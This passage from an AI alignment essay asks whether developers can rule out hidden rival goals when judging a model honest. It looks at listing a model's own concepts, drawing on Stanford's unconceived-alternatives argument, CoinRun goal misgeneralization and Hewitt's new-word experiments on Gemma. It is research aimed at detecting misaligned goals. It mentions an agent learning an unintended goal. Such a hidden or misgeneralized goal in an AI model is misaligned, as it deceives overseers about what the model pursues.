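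A developer reasons the same way when they conclude that a model is honest after ruling out every rival goal they could think of. Suppose they start by giving honesty a probability of 50%, the rivals they have thought of 30%, and all other goals 20%. If their tests rule out all the rivals they have thought of, the probability of honesty rises to 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. If their list had left only 5% for other goals, it would have risen to 0.5/0.55, or about 91%. But they have no obvious way to estimate how much probability to give goals they haven't thought of.

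A list drawn from the model's own concepts reduces this problem, because it doesn't depend on what the developer thinks of. In CoinRun, people had to realise that an agent might learn to move right instead of getting the coin. If the agent had represented "right-hand wall" as a separate concept, someone going through the list would have found it without first suspecting a problem. The benefit could be greater for a system like AlphaZero, because some of the relevant concepts don't come from people.

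The list helps less with the kind of failure Stanford describes. Darwin presumably had the concepts of a parent, a child, inheritance and a common cause, but he lacked a particular way of combining them, which a list of his concepts would not have supplied. Later biology also needed concepts that nobody had in his time. Similarly, a list could omit a rival goal because the goal combines known concepts in a way the list doesn't show, or because it needs a concept that nobody has yet.

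People also have to understand what is on the list. One of Hewitt and colleagues' new words meant a single-sentence answer, and Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for it. Asking for "a lack answer" shortened Gemma's answers from about 43 sentences to 16 on average, and also made a Gemini model's answers much shorter. Hardly anyone would expect "lack" to have this effect, so a reader who saw an entry labeled "lack" would probably misunderstand it.

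Checking that a description has the right effect isn't always enough, either. The English instruction for Hewitt and colleagues' "incorrect answer" word scored 127% for incorrectness, higher than the training examples themselves. But it didn't describe quite the same thing, because it called for things like random strings of characters and misspellings, whereas the examples were simply wrong answers.

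Stanford's case rests on the historical record, and researchers could create a similar record for neural networks. They could list the concepts in an early version of a model, continue training it until it had a goal they could identify by other means, and check whether the concepts on the early list were enough to express that goal. Repeating this for many models would give a rough estimate of how often the list leaves out the right answer. This method would work best for small agents, whose goals are easier to identify, and we would have to guess how well the estimate applied to much more capable systems.
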